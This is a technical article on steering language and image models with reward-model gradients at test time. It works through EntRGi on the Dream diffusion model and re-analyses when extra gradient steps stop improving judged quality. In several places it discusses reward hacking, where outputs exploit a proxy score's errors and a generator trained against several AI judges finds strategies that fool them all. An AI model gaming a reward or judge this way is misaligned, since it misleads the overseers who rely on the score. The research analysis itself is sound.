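# Test-time gradient steering against a reward model: when more optimisation steps stop improving quality

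## Reward models, gradient steps and the meaning of over-optimisation

Test-time gradient steering changes a generative model's output without retraining the model. A second network, the reward model, gives a draft output a score meant to predict how much people would like it. Because the reward model is differentiable, one can compute which small changes to the draft would raise the score fastest, make those changes, and repeat. Researchers have applied the method to text and images. The score usually rises with each step, but the output often improves for a while and then stops improving or gets worse when judged by people or by a measure not used in the steering. Users therefore have to decide how many steps to take.

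### Where the score comes from

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer or a good picture, but people can usually say which of two they like better. Reward models start from such choices. In the standard recipe, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out step by step, developers take a pretrained language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two such numbers into a probability:

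P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs.

Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing in isolation, and a 7 on one prompt need not be better than a 4 on another. This doesn't affect steering, because a constant has a gradient of zero, but it matters a good deal for comparisons of average rewards between datasets or reward models.

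The accuracy of these predictions varies with the size of the model and the benchmark. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of reward models that researchers have since used to steer text. The models were trained on 26 million preference pairs. Human annotators helped label the first million or so, and language models and an earlier reward model labelled and filtered the rest. On a benchmark of real human preferences, where a coin toss would score 50%, the 0.6-billion-parameter model picked the response that people preferred 65.3% of the time, the 1.7-billion model 67.6% and the 4-billion model 69.5%. Some of the errors presumably reflect disagreement between people, which no score could predict. The same three models get 85% to 93% on RewardBench, an older and more widely quoted test, but Liu and colleagues found that gains in that range often fail to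 carry over to other benchmarks.

The score is therefore a proxy, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes as a lossy compression. It reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to one number, so a valid proof can get the same score as a fabricated one. Where an AI system supplied the preference labels, the reward model also inherits that system's blind spots. The score is least reliable on out-of-distribution outputs, meaning those unlike anything in the preference data.

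### The basic update

Write x for the quantity that the method changes and R(x) for the reward model's score of the resulting output. One gradient step is

x(k+1) = x(k) + η ∇R(x(k))

Here k counts the steps and η is the step size. Each entry of the gradient ∇R is the rate at which the score would change if the corresponding component of x increased slightly. Only x changes during the process, while the weights of the generator and the reward model stay fixed. The process starts over for each new prompt.

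The update needs an x made of continuous numbers. An image qualifies, but a finished sentence is a string of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), and there is no such thing as a slightly different token. In practice researchers usually move something further upstream, in one of these places:

- Token probabilities. Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, work with a language model that starts from a fully blanked-out text and fills it in over many rounds. In each round the model proposes a probability for every vocabulary item at every blank. The method takes M gradient steps on the raw numbers behind those probabilities before the model commits to a few more tokens.
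- Hidden states. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, take an ordinary left-to-right language model and add a correction to its last-layer internal state before it produces each token. The gradient comes from a small extra network, which they trained to predict, from the state of an unfinished response, the reward that the finished one will get.
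- Noise. An image diffusion model turns random noise into a picture. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, treat the noise as x, and compute the gradient backwards from the score, through the picture and the whole generation process, to the noise.

"Ten steps" can mean ten per round of filling in, ten per token, or ten for an entire picture, depending on the method. The step size matters too, since ten steps of size 0.1 can take x about as far as one step of size 1. Kong and colleagues treat step count and step size as a single control, and keep both small so that the edited state stays near the original. Raw step counts can therefore be compared within one method at one step size, but comparing them between methods is close to meaningless.

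### Two other ways to use a reward model

In best-of-N, the generator produces N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This uses no gradient. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that such methods depend on the generator's coverage, roughly how much probability it already gives to good responses. If one response in a thousand is good, a batch of sixteen will contain a good one less than 2% of the time.

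The same restriction offers some protection. Every output of best-of-N is something the generator produced unaided, and the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the ordinary ones is at most log N − (N−1)/N. This bound is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so moving much further from the generator's usual behaviour takes a vastly larger N. Gradient steps have no such built-in ceiling, and enough of them can move x to a point that ordinary sampling would almost never reach. A language model normally gives every possible string some positive probability, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, so the methods differ in how much of that space they can reach on a realistic budget.

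Training against the reward model, usually by reinforcement learning, changes the generator's weights, so the effect persists across all later prompts, along with any unwanted behaviour the generator learns. Training takes a lot of compute up front and must be repeated for each new reward model. Steering requires extra compute for every output, but it lets a user switch reward models without retraining the generator.

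### What counts as over-optimisation

All of these methods can over-optimise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label the training data for smaller proxy models. They then optimised against the proxies by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning. The gold score first rose and then fell, along curves regular enough to fit with simple formulas.

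Over-optimisation is different from overfitting, though the two are easily confused. A model that overfits does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, by the same measure. Lambert explains that in over-optimisation the score does rise on new examples, but it imperfectly measures what people want.

Under Wahi's test, a step over-optimises if it raises the proxy reward but lowers independently measured performance. Applying the test means plotting the proxy reward and an external quality measure against the number of steps and checking whether each rises or falls.

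If the proxy reward and external quality both rise, the extra steps are improving the output. If the proxy reward rises while external quality falls, the model is over-optimised in the strict sense. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a clear example of the first case turning into the second, though in training rather than steering. It follows a language model through 600 training steps on medical questions, with checklists as the reward. The proxy and external scores rise together until about step 240. The external score then peaks at 31.2% and declines while the proxy keeps rising to 72%, so the model is worse at step 600 than at step 240.

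In a milder case, the proxy rises while quality stays flat. Wahi reports an example in which a revised prompt copied an AI judge's favoured vocabulary. This raised the rate at which the judge approved a system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. Steps like this waste computing time but don't lower quality.

When both curves fall, the result points to a problem with the optimiser rather than over-optimisation, because gradient ascent is meant to raise the proxy. Tang and colleagues prove that, for image noise, each step raises the expected reward until the gradient vanishes, provided the step size is below 2/L, where L bounds how quickly the gradient can change as the noise changes. Above that limit the guarantee no longer holds, as a one-dimensional example shows. The function R(x) = −x²/2 has its maximum at x = 0, and its L is 1.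 Starting from x = 4 with a step size of 0.5, the update gives 2, then 1, and the score rises from −8 to −2 to −0.5. With a step size of 2.5, it gives −6, then 9. Each step goes in the right direction but overshoots the maximum so far that the score falls, from −8 to −18 to −40.5. A poor approximation to the gradient can have a similar effect, which is a risk with text because the choice of a token is not differentiable.

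If the proxy score is falling, the user should try a smaller step size or a better gradient. If it is rising while quality falls, the user needs fewer steps or a better reward model, and a more efficient optimiser may only make quality decline sooner. Readers can't distinguish these two situations when an experiment reports only the quality curve.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied best-of-N and related methods in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They list four ways true quality can change as optimisation gets stronger: it can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. Quality therefore doesn't always peak partway through, and if it declines from the start, the best number of steps is zero.

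### What makes a quality measure external

Everything above depends on the second curve, so the choice of measure behind it matters. At a minimum, the optimisation must not use that measure. This is not enough to make the measure reliable, because it can still have the same errors as the reward model.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again varying only the seed. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The researchers then used one model to select the best-of-N output and the others to score it. The selecting model gave the output the highest score, models from the same pretrained copy scored it lower, and models from a different copy scored it lower still. Even models from different copies had some errors in common, and averaging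 several reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

Many recent experiments use a large general-purpose language model as the judge instead. This makes the judge more independent of the reward model, but it is hard to say how much more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten small open-weight judges choose between pairs of responses with known correct choices, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the judges' errors. By a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the correlation, those ten judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Between frontier and small judges, the correlation was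 only 0.07 on the same benchmark. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who steers with a small reward model and evaluates with a frontier one, though less so because language models labelled so much of the data behind reward models such as Skywork's.

Adding more judges of the same sort is a weak remedy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a generator trained against the average verdict of four different language models still found strategies that worked on all of them. Single judges also have biases in a known direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents that a judge tends to inflate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one.

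Steering moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. A judge that shares the reward model's errors will overrate them too, so its scores should start to fall too late or not at all. A fall in its scores is therefore fairly good evidence that quality has really declined, while a continued rise is much weaker evidence of real improvement. The exception is a judge with a separate bias, such as one against long answers, whose scores could fall when no human reader would notice a decline.

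Human ratings and checkable answers avoid most of this problem. People's errors have no particular reason to match a network's, though raters are noisy and expensive, and some overlap remains if they share the tastes of the people who labelled the preference data. Checkable answers are better still where they exist. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known solutions. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward model's score stayed high, a result that doesn't depend on any judge's opinion. However, a correct final number doesn't show whether the explanation was clear. Wahi calls true reward an idealisation for this sort of reason, and asks each study to state what its independent evaluation measures.

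## How reward gradients steer a diffusion language model

Tejaswi and colleagues steer a masked diffusion language model, which fills in blanks in no fixed order, whereas most language models write from left to right. The model guesses every blank in every round, so a reward model can score a rough draft of the whole answer while most of it can still change. Their steering method, EntRGi (Entropy-aware Reward Guidance), relies on this property. Their main difficulty was passing a gradient through the choice of a token.

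### Filling in the blanks

Most of their steering experiments use Dream 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained it by replacing a random share of the tokens in each text with a mask token and training the network to predict the original tokens. The share varies from almost none to all of the text, so the network learns to continue from any stage of completion. It can use the words on both sides of a masked token.

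Dream's training began from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model, so Dream inherited Qwen's vocabulary. The Skywork reward models used here also descend from Qwen models. EntRGi depends on this shared vocabulary because it needs the reward model to have an entry for every token the generator might choose. With LLaDA, a diffusion model with its own vocabulary, about half the tokens had no counterpart, and Tejaswi and colleagues gave those tokens no gradient. Steering still produced higher rewards than best-of-4.

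To generate text, the network reads the prompt and the partly filled response and outputs a list of raw numbers, the logits, for each blank. The softmax function turns each list into probabilities q over the K tokens of the vocabulary. The program then looks for the blank whose distribution has the lowest entropy,

H(q) = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

which is 0 when one token has all the probability and log K when every token is equally likely. It draws a token for that blank, and the token stays in place for good. The other blanks remain blank, and the next round, called a denoising step, begins. The responses in the main experiments are 128 tokens long, with one token filled in per step, so each response takes 128 denoising steps.

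### Three inputs for the reward model

A reward model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers, in a table. Everything after the lookup is differentiable, but the token itself is drawn at random from the probabilities given by the generator's logits. If the probability of "mat" rises from 0.700 to 0.701, the draw nearly always gives the same token as before and the score stays the same. Occasionally the token switches and the score jumps, but neither outcome provides a usable slope.

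One way round this is to skip the draw and feed the reward model a soft embedding, the average of all the rows weighted by their probabilities:

ē = Σ qᵢ Eᵢ

The blended embedding changes smoothly with the logits, so the gradient is exact. But the reward model was trained only on real rows of the embedding table, so a blend of "sat", "mat" and forty other words is out-of-distribution, and its score may mean very little.

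The alternative is to draw a token, give the reward model its real embedding ẽ (the hard input), and then compute the gradient as if the input had been the average. In symbols,

ê = ē + sg(ẽ − ē)

where sg, for "stop gradient", marks a quantity that counts towards the value but that the differentiation treats as a constant. The two ē terms cancel in the value, which leaves ẽ, while the derivative passes through the first ē only. This is the straight-through gradient. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and call it "clearly a biased estimator". It has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, they add, but not necessarily through several. Bias has not stopped people from using it: *VGAS* (2026), a later paper on steering masked diffusion models,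 describes a variant with added random noise as the standard fix.

In *Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Rout, Lugmayr and colleagues (2025) used the straight-through gradient in Anchored Posterior Sampling (APS), mainly to restore damaged images. Their image model uses visual tokens whose embeddings contain only +1s and −1s, and APS rounds the average embedding to the nearest of these. The text version that Tejaswi and colleagues use for comparison replaces the rounding with a random draw. In their slides on EntRGi, they suggest that the mismatch between value and gradient does less harm with images.

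Rout and colleagues also tested APS on Dream, using 20 questions and three gradient steps per denoising step. The proxy reward rose from 1.00 to 1.38, and a separate judge's score rose from 3.75 to 4.58. These gains are encouraging, but the sample is very small, and the reward model and the judge both came from the Qwen3 family.

EntRGi mixes the soft and hard inputs, separately at each blank:

ê = ē + sg(w(ẽ − ē)), with w = H(q) / log K

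When one token dominates the distribution, w is close to 0 and the input is nearly the soft embedding, which is then close to a real token's embedding. When the distribution is flat, w approaches 1 and the input is nearly the drawn token's embedding.

### The two errors, with three tokens

The choice of input to the reward model trades approximation error against vocabulary error. The approximation error is ‖ê − ē‖, the distance between the point where the reward model computes the score and the point through which the gradient passes. The vocabulary error is the distance from ê to the nearest real token embedding, so it measures how much ê differs from the reward model's usual inputs.

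Suppose the vocabulary consists of "sat", "mat" and "hat", with embeddings (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The soft embedding is then the list of probabilities. For probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80, and dividing by log 3 = 1.10 gives w = 0.73. If the draw gives "mat", the distance between the soft embedding and the drawn token is √(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.37. The table gives the two errors, approximation first, for this case and two others in which "mat" is also drawn.

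| Probabilities (sat, mat, hat) | w | Soft embedding | Straight-through | EntRGi mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 / 0.024 | 0.024 / 0 | 0.002 / 0.022 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.73 | 0 / 0.37 | 0.37 / 0 | 0.27 / 0.10 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.00 | 0 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0 | 0.82 / 0 |

In every row the two errors add up to the same total whichever input one picks, so the mixture only changes how that total is divided between them. An unlucky draw makes the total much larger. If the draw in the middle row had been "hat", the straight-through error would have been 1.16, and the update would have used a slope measured at a word with a probability of only 10%.

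The three-token example is misleading about the size of w in practice. With a real vocabulary, log K is about 11, so the same 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 split would give w = 0.07, and the reward model would receive an almost entirely soft input. The mixture is therefore mostly the soft embedding whenever a blank has only a few plausible candidates.

### The algorithm

The procedure for one response runs as follows.

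1. Fill the response with 128 blanks.
2. Run the diffusion model once on the prompt and the response so far, and copy its logits for every blank into a working variable ψ.
3. Compute q = softmax(ψ/τ) at every blank. The temperature τ controls how strongly the probability concentrates on the leading tokens.
4. At every blank, draw a token, compute the average embedding and w, and form the mixture ê. Tokens already in place enter with their ordinary embeddings.
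5. Score the whole sequence with the reward model, compute the gradient of the score with respect to ψ, and add η times that gradient to ψ. The step size η is 0.5.
6. Do steps 3 to 5 M times in all.
7. Recompute q from the final ψ, choose the blank with the lowest entropy, draw its token and fix it in place. Discard ψ and return to step 2, until no blanks remain.

The main experiments use M = 3, which makes 3 × 128 = 384 reward gradients per response.

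Only the newly fixed token carries over from one denoising step to the next, so the 384 gradients are not successive updates to the same logits. The method discards the edited logits for all the other blanks, and the diffusion model proposes new ones from the updated text. In the first denoising step, the method edits 128 positions and keeps the result for one. No logit is ever more than three updates away from the model's proposal. The effects can still accumulate through the text, since an odd word fixed early influences every later proposal. Steering can also change the order in which blanks are filled, because the program chooses which blank to fill after the updates.

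The size of an update depends on the probabilities. Let sᵢ be the rate at which the score would rise if the input moved in the direction of token i's embedding, and let s̄ be the average of these rates weighted by q. The gradient for token i's logit is then

qᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) / τ

Suppose the probabilities are again 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, with τ = 1 and rates of 2 for "sat", 0 for "mat" and −1 for "hat". The probability-weighted average rate is 0.3, so the gradients are 0.34, −0.21 and −0.13. One step of size 0.5 raises "sat" from 20% to 25%. Three steps, if the rates stay the same, raise it to 40% and lower "mat" from 70% to 52%. Because of the factor qᵢ, a token with a one-in-a-million probability barely moves, however high its rate is. With a small M, steering therefore mostly shifts probability among tokens that were already plausible under the generator.

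### Results with three gradient steps

Tejaswi and colleagues used 320 prompts from each of three benchmarks, Reward-Bench-2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, with five random seeds. For every prompt they generated four responses with steering and four without. The reward in the table is the highest among the four finished responses, so the steered results combine steering with best-of-4 selection. The external quality measure is LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge that grades each response from 1 to 5 on five questions about relevance, correctness, clarity, completeness and harmlessness. These results are for τ = 0.7.

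| Reward model | Prompts | Reward, best-of-4 | Reward, EntRGi | Judge, best-of-4 | Judge, EntRGi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | Reward-Bench-2 | 2.29 | 3.07 | 4.13 | 4.21 |
| 0.6B | JudgeBench | 2.01 | 2.50 | 3.88 | 3.92 |
| 0.6B | RM-Bench | 4.09 | 4.49 | 4.01 | 3.98 |
| 1.7B | Reward-Bench-2 | 2.99 | 3.91 | 4.15 | 4.25 |
| 1.7B | JudgeBench | 1.65 | 2.44 | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| 1.7B | RM-Bench | 5.11 | 5.70 | 4.02 | 4.04 |
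| 4B | Reward-Bench-2 | 10.27 | 11.40 | 4.15 | 4.29 |
| 4B | JudgeBench | 7.68 | 8.60 | 3.92 | 3.97 |
| 4B | RM-Bench | 13.03 | 13.67 | 4.06 | 4.09 |

The reward rises in all nine rows, by 0.40 to 1.13. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, gaps of that size correspond to a predicted probability of roughly 60% to 76% that people prefer the steered response. The judge's score rises in eight rows, but by at most 0.14 on a five-point scale, and several of the gains are about as large as the standard errors of 0.01 to 0.04. In the remaining row, RM-Bench with the smallest reward model, the reward rises by 0.40 while the judge's score falls from 4.01 to 3.98. That drop is too small to count as a decline, so this looks like the mild case in which the proxy improves and quality stays the same.

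Halving the number of denoising steps to 64, so that the model fills in two tokens at a time, lowers the judge's score for best-of-4 on Reward-Bench-2 from 4.15 to 3.80. That loss is more than twice the largest gain from steering in the table.

The judge is also less independent than its size suggests, because this version of LMUnit is built on Qwen2.5, and the generator and reward models also derive from Qwen models. All of them may well share errors, so gains of a few hundredths call for caution.

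In a smaller test with 32 prompts, EntRGi with M = 3 ran at about half the speed of best-of-4, so best-of-8 would have been a fairer comparison. With M = 1, EntRGi matched the speed of best-of-4, and its highest reward was lower than best-of-4's with the 0.6B reward model (1.77 against 1.89) but higher with the 1.7B one (2.64 against 2.49). Its average reward over all four responses was clearly higher with both reward models. Steering therefore improves the typical response, but it is uncertain whether it improves the best one when running time is equal. The later *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) computes the reward gradient once per decoding step and reuses it for several tokens, which makes generation up to 4.4 times faster at similar quality.

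The benefit of entropy weighting seems to depend on the temperature. With the 1.7B reward model on Reward-Bench-2, the plain soft embedding reaches a reward of 3.95, slightly above EntRGi's 3.91, and APS reaches 3.62. At a temperature of 0.1, EntRGi leads with 3.07, followed by APS with 2.95 and the soft embedding with 2.19. The soft embedding's low score is surprising, because a low temperature pushes soft embeddings towards real tokens, which should make them more reliable. Averaged over all four responses, however, the soft embedding and EntRGi both score 1.62 and APS scores 1.47, so the soft embedding steers the typical response as well as EntRGi does. Its four responses are probably too similar for selecting the best one to gain much, whereas the random draws in APS and EntRGi add variety. The mixture's main advantage seems to be that it stays competitive at both temperatures. Reversing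 the weights, so that uncertain blanks get the soft input, lowered the judge's score on JudgeBench from 3.98 to 3.90, which is modest evidence that the original direction of the weighting is right.

### Soft gradients and real text

During denoising, the reward model scores partly soft inputs, but its final score and the judge's are both for real text. The soft inputs differ most from real text in the early steps, when the average entropy is around 4 to 6, against a maximum of about 11. As a result, w averages between 0.36 and 0.55, and the input is roughly half blend and half token. The approximation error shrinks to zero as the blanks fill up, but by then the words chosen early are fixed.

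Using fully hard inputs would still leave a problem that neither error measures. The method draws the token at each blank independently, so an early draft may read "a cat mat an". Every token is real and the vocabulary error is zero, but the string resembles nothing in preference data made up of finished answers. The gradient for one blank depends on the whole sequence, so a well-determined word can get a poor update because its neighbours are nonsense.

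Gradient steering can fail even when the reward model agrees with people about every finished text. The model's scores for blends of tokens and jumbled drafts could still be arbitrary, because no human judgments constrained them, and gradient ascent would follow those scores anyway. Some directions raise the score only for blends that lie between real tokens, and that gain disappears when the program draws an actual word.

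The two failures affect the measurements differently. If steering exploits soft inputs, the score rises during the gradient steps but the reward of the finished text does not. If it exploits mistaken preferences, the reward of the finished text rises too, and only the external measure stalls or falls. The rewards in the table are for finished text, so those gains remained after the soft inputs were converted into words. On RM-Bench with the smallest reward model, soft inputs alone therefore can't explain why the judge's score failed to rise. More preference data would help against mistaken preferences but wouldn't train a reward model to score soft inputs. A larger M gives steering more opportunity to exploit either weakness, and when Tejaswi and colleagues varied it from 1 to 5, the best value differed between the prompt sets.

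## One to five gradient steps on three prompt sets

Tejaswi and colleagues used M = 3 gradient steps per denoising step for their main results. In a separate experiment, they ran EntRGi with every M from 1 to 5, using the same generator, benchmarks and reward models and a temperature of 0.7. A response takes 128 reward gradients when M = 1 and 640 when M = 5. For each setting, they report the reward of the finished text and its score from an outside judge.

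A caption in the paper states that the judge's score "collapses beyond M=4", which the researchers interpret as a sign of over-optimisation. The tables support a weaker claim. On one of the three prompt sets, the score declines after M = 4, and this decline is probably real but small. On another, it declines between M = 3 and M = 4, but this could easily be noise. On the third, it does not decline.

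### Where the prompts come from

All three sets are benchmarks for testing reward models or AI judges. Each prompt comes with good and bad responses, and the model being tested has to pick out the good ones. The steering experiment needs only the prompts, because Dream writes new responses to them.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the first set, listed as Reward-Bench-2 in the earlier table, and contains 1,865 prompts. About 70% are questions that real users asked a chatbot and no earlier benchmark had used. The largest groups test whether a response stays on topic (495 prompts), avoids factual errors (475) and handles harmful requests properly (450). The rest are mathematics problems (183), requests with a precise constraint, such as avoiding the letter u (160), and questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow (102).

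*JudgeBench* (2024) introduced the second set to test language models that act as judges. It has 350 pairs of responses to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and exactly one response in each pair is objectively correct. According to the review article *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), strong models such as GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing, and the reward models of the time picked the correct response in 59% to 64% of pairs.

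RM-Bench has about 1,330 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each has three good and three bad responses, written in a concise style, a detailed plain style and a detailed style with formatting (*AdaJudge*, 2026). Comparing a short correct response with a long, formatted wrong one shows whether a reward model is scoring content or presentation. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when style favoured the bad response. The Skywork models came later, and Liu and colleagues report that they resist style bias well, so they may not have this weakness to the same degree.

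### The judge and its five questions

The external quality measure is again LMUnit, for which Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) trained language models to grade a response against one stated criterion at a time, using preference pairs, numerical ratings and written explanations. Tejaswi and colleagues use the version built on Qwen2.5-72B and take the unweighted average of its scores for relevance, correctness, clarity, completeness and harmlessness. Each score can be fractional because LMUnit averages the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, so a 70% probability of a 4 and a 30% probability of a 5 give 4.3. Fractional scores matter here because the effects are a few hundredths of a point, and a small change in a response would often leave a whole-number grade unchanged.

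Averaging over five questions also makes a drop on only one of them look smaller. If steering lowered only the accuracy score, a fall of 0.09 in the average would mean a fall of 0.45 on the accuracy question. The harmlessness question probably adds little information on ordinary prompts, since nearly every response should score well on it.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the grades from the Qwen version of the judge had correlations of 0.74 and 0.70 with human ratings on two benchmarks. It also agreed with experts' choices between long answers 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. These figures are respectable, but in the steering experiment Tejaswi and colleagues give the judge only the prompt, the response and the question. It can also use a scoring guide and a reference answer. In a test of the sister model built on Llama 3.1 70B, adding both raised the two correlations from 0.67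 to 0.72 and from 0.61 to 0.68.

Weighting the questions equally may also make the judge less accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues wrote eight general questions, five of which closely resemble those that Tejaswi and colleagues use. On the difficult chat comparisons in the original RewardBench, the unweighted average of all eight picked the better response 79.9% of the time, while a single question about helpfulness picked it 86.0% of the time. The steering experiment has no counterpart to the other three questions, one of which is whether the response is succinct. A judge that scores completeness but not brevity could favour padding, although a limit of 128 tokens leaves little room for it.

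It also matters whether the judge is better than the reward models it checks. On RewardBench 2, where the task is to find the one good response among four and guessing gives about 25%, Malik and colleagues report an overall score of 82.1 for this version of LMUnit and 75.5 for the 4B Skywork model. LMUnit's score drops to 78.1 when it uses one general question for all prompts instead of a question tailored to each group.

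The judge outperforms the reward model mainly on factual accuracy (87.2 against 77.4), precise instructions (54.4 against 46.3) and questions with several good answers (90.1 against 67.4). The reward model is slightly ahead on mathematics (73.2 against 72.7) and safety (92.2 against 91.3). So when the two disagree about a mathematics response, there is no strong reason to trust the judge over the reward model. This is a problem for JudgeBench and RM-Bench, which both include mathematics.

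### Averages over the three reward models

Tejaswi and colleagues report results separately for each of three reward models, and the table below shows the averages. For example, the judge's scores on RM-Bench at M = 5 are 3.99, 4.05 and 4.06, which average 4.03. As in the main results, each prompt's reward is the highest among its four finished responses.

| Prompts | Measure | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | M = 4 | M = 5 |
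| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench 2 | Reward | 6.05 | 6.22 | 6.52 | 6.66 | 6.79 |
| RewardBench 2 | Judge | 4.28 | 4.27 | 4.26 | 4.30 | 4.31 |
| JudgeBench | Reward | 4.31 | 4.44 | 4.66 | 4.82 | 4.61 |
| JudgeBench | Judge | 3.96 | 3.96 | 4.02 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| RM-Bench | Reward | 7.55 | 7.68 | 7.89 | 8.05 | 7.94 |
| RM-Bench | Judge | 4.08 | 4.11 | 4.08 | 4.12 | 4.03 |

The 4B model's scores are roughly six to nine points higher than the other two models', so only differences within a reward row are meaningful.

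On RewardBench 2, the reward rises with every extra step, by 0.74 in total. From this gap, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would prefer the M = 5 response about 68% of the time. The judge's score rises by only 0.03 in total. It slips by about 0.01 at M = 3 and then recovers, which Tejaswi and colleagues describe as an initial decline. This dip isn't consistent across the individual reward models. At M = 2, the judge's score falls from 4.28 to 4.20 with the 0.6B model but rises from 4.27 to 4.33 with the 1.7B model. There is no turning point between M = 1 and M = 5, and the most natural reading is that the proxy improves while quality stays about the same.

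The pattern is clearer on JudgeBench. The second step raises the reward and leaves the judge's score unchanged, and the third raises both. The fourth raises the reward by another 0.15 but lowers the judge's score by 0.06, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense, though the score only returns to its M = 1 level. At M = 5 the reward falls by 0.21 and the judge's score stays at 3.96, so the judge's score doesn't collapse beyond M = 4 on this set.

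RM-Bench fits the caption best, since the judge's score falls from 4.12 to 4.03 at the fifth step. However, the average reward also falls, from 8.05 to 7.94, and a drop in both measures usually suggests a problem with the optimiser. The results for the individual reward models show how the two declines differ.

| Change in M | Reward model | Change in reward | Change in judge's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
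| JudgeBench, 3 to 4 | 0.6B | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| JudgeBench, 3 to 4 | 1.7B | +0.26 | −0.08 |
| JudgeBench, 3 to 4 | 4B | +0.19 | −0.02 |
| RM-Bench, 4 to 5 | 0.6B | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| RM-Bench, 4 to 5 | 1.7B | −0.35 | −0.09 |
| RM-Bench, 4 to 5 | 4B | −0.04 | −0.10 |

On JudgeBench, all three reward models show the strict pattern, although the reward gain with the 0.6B model is negligible. On RM-Bench, only the 0.6B model shows it. The reward drops by a third of a point with the 1.7B model and hardly changes with the 4B model.

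A fifth step could have raised the score of the partly soft drafts while lowering that of the finished text. An overly long total step, or chance, could also have lowered the final score. Distinguishing these explanations would require the reward model's scores during the gradient steps as well as at the end.

Selecting the best of four responses doesn't explain the fall on RM-Bench, because the mean reward of all four, averaged over the reward models, also peaks at M = 4. It rises from 5.32 to 5.74 and then drops to 5.50. On RewardBench 2, the same mean rises from 4.31 at M = 1 to 5.05 at M = 5, levelling off between M = 3 and M = 4.

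### Is the decline larger than the noise?

Each score in the original tables comes with a standard error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of an average over three reward models is

s = ⅓ √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²)

For the judge on RM-Bench, the three standard errors at M = 4 are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.03, which gives 0.022 for the average. At M = 5 they are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06, which gives 0.027. The standard error of the difference is √(0.022² + 0.027²) = 0.035. The fall of 0.09 is about 2.6 times that, and chance alone would produce a difference that big in either direction about 1% of the time.

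The same calculation for JudgeBench gives standard errors of 0.027 at M = 3, 0.031 at M = 4 and 0.041 for the difference. The fall is 0.057 before rounding, or 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six, so this is weak evidence of a real decline.

Even the RM-Bench result is less certain than the 1% figure suggests, because nobody had singled out the move from M = 4 to M = 5 in advance. If none of the twelve moves (four on each of three prompt sets) reflected a real change, the probability that at least one would reach 2.6 standard errors is about 11%. This treats the moves as independent, which is only roughly right because neighbouring moves share a value. Measuring from M = 4 also makes the decline look larger, because M = 4 happens to have the highest score. M = 5 is 0.06, or 2.2 standard errors, below the average of the other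 four settings.

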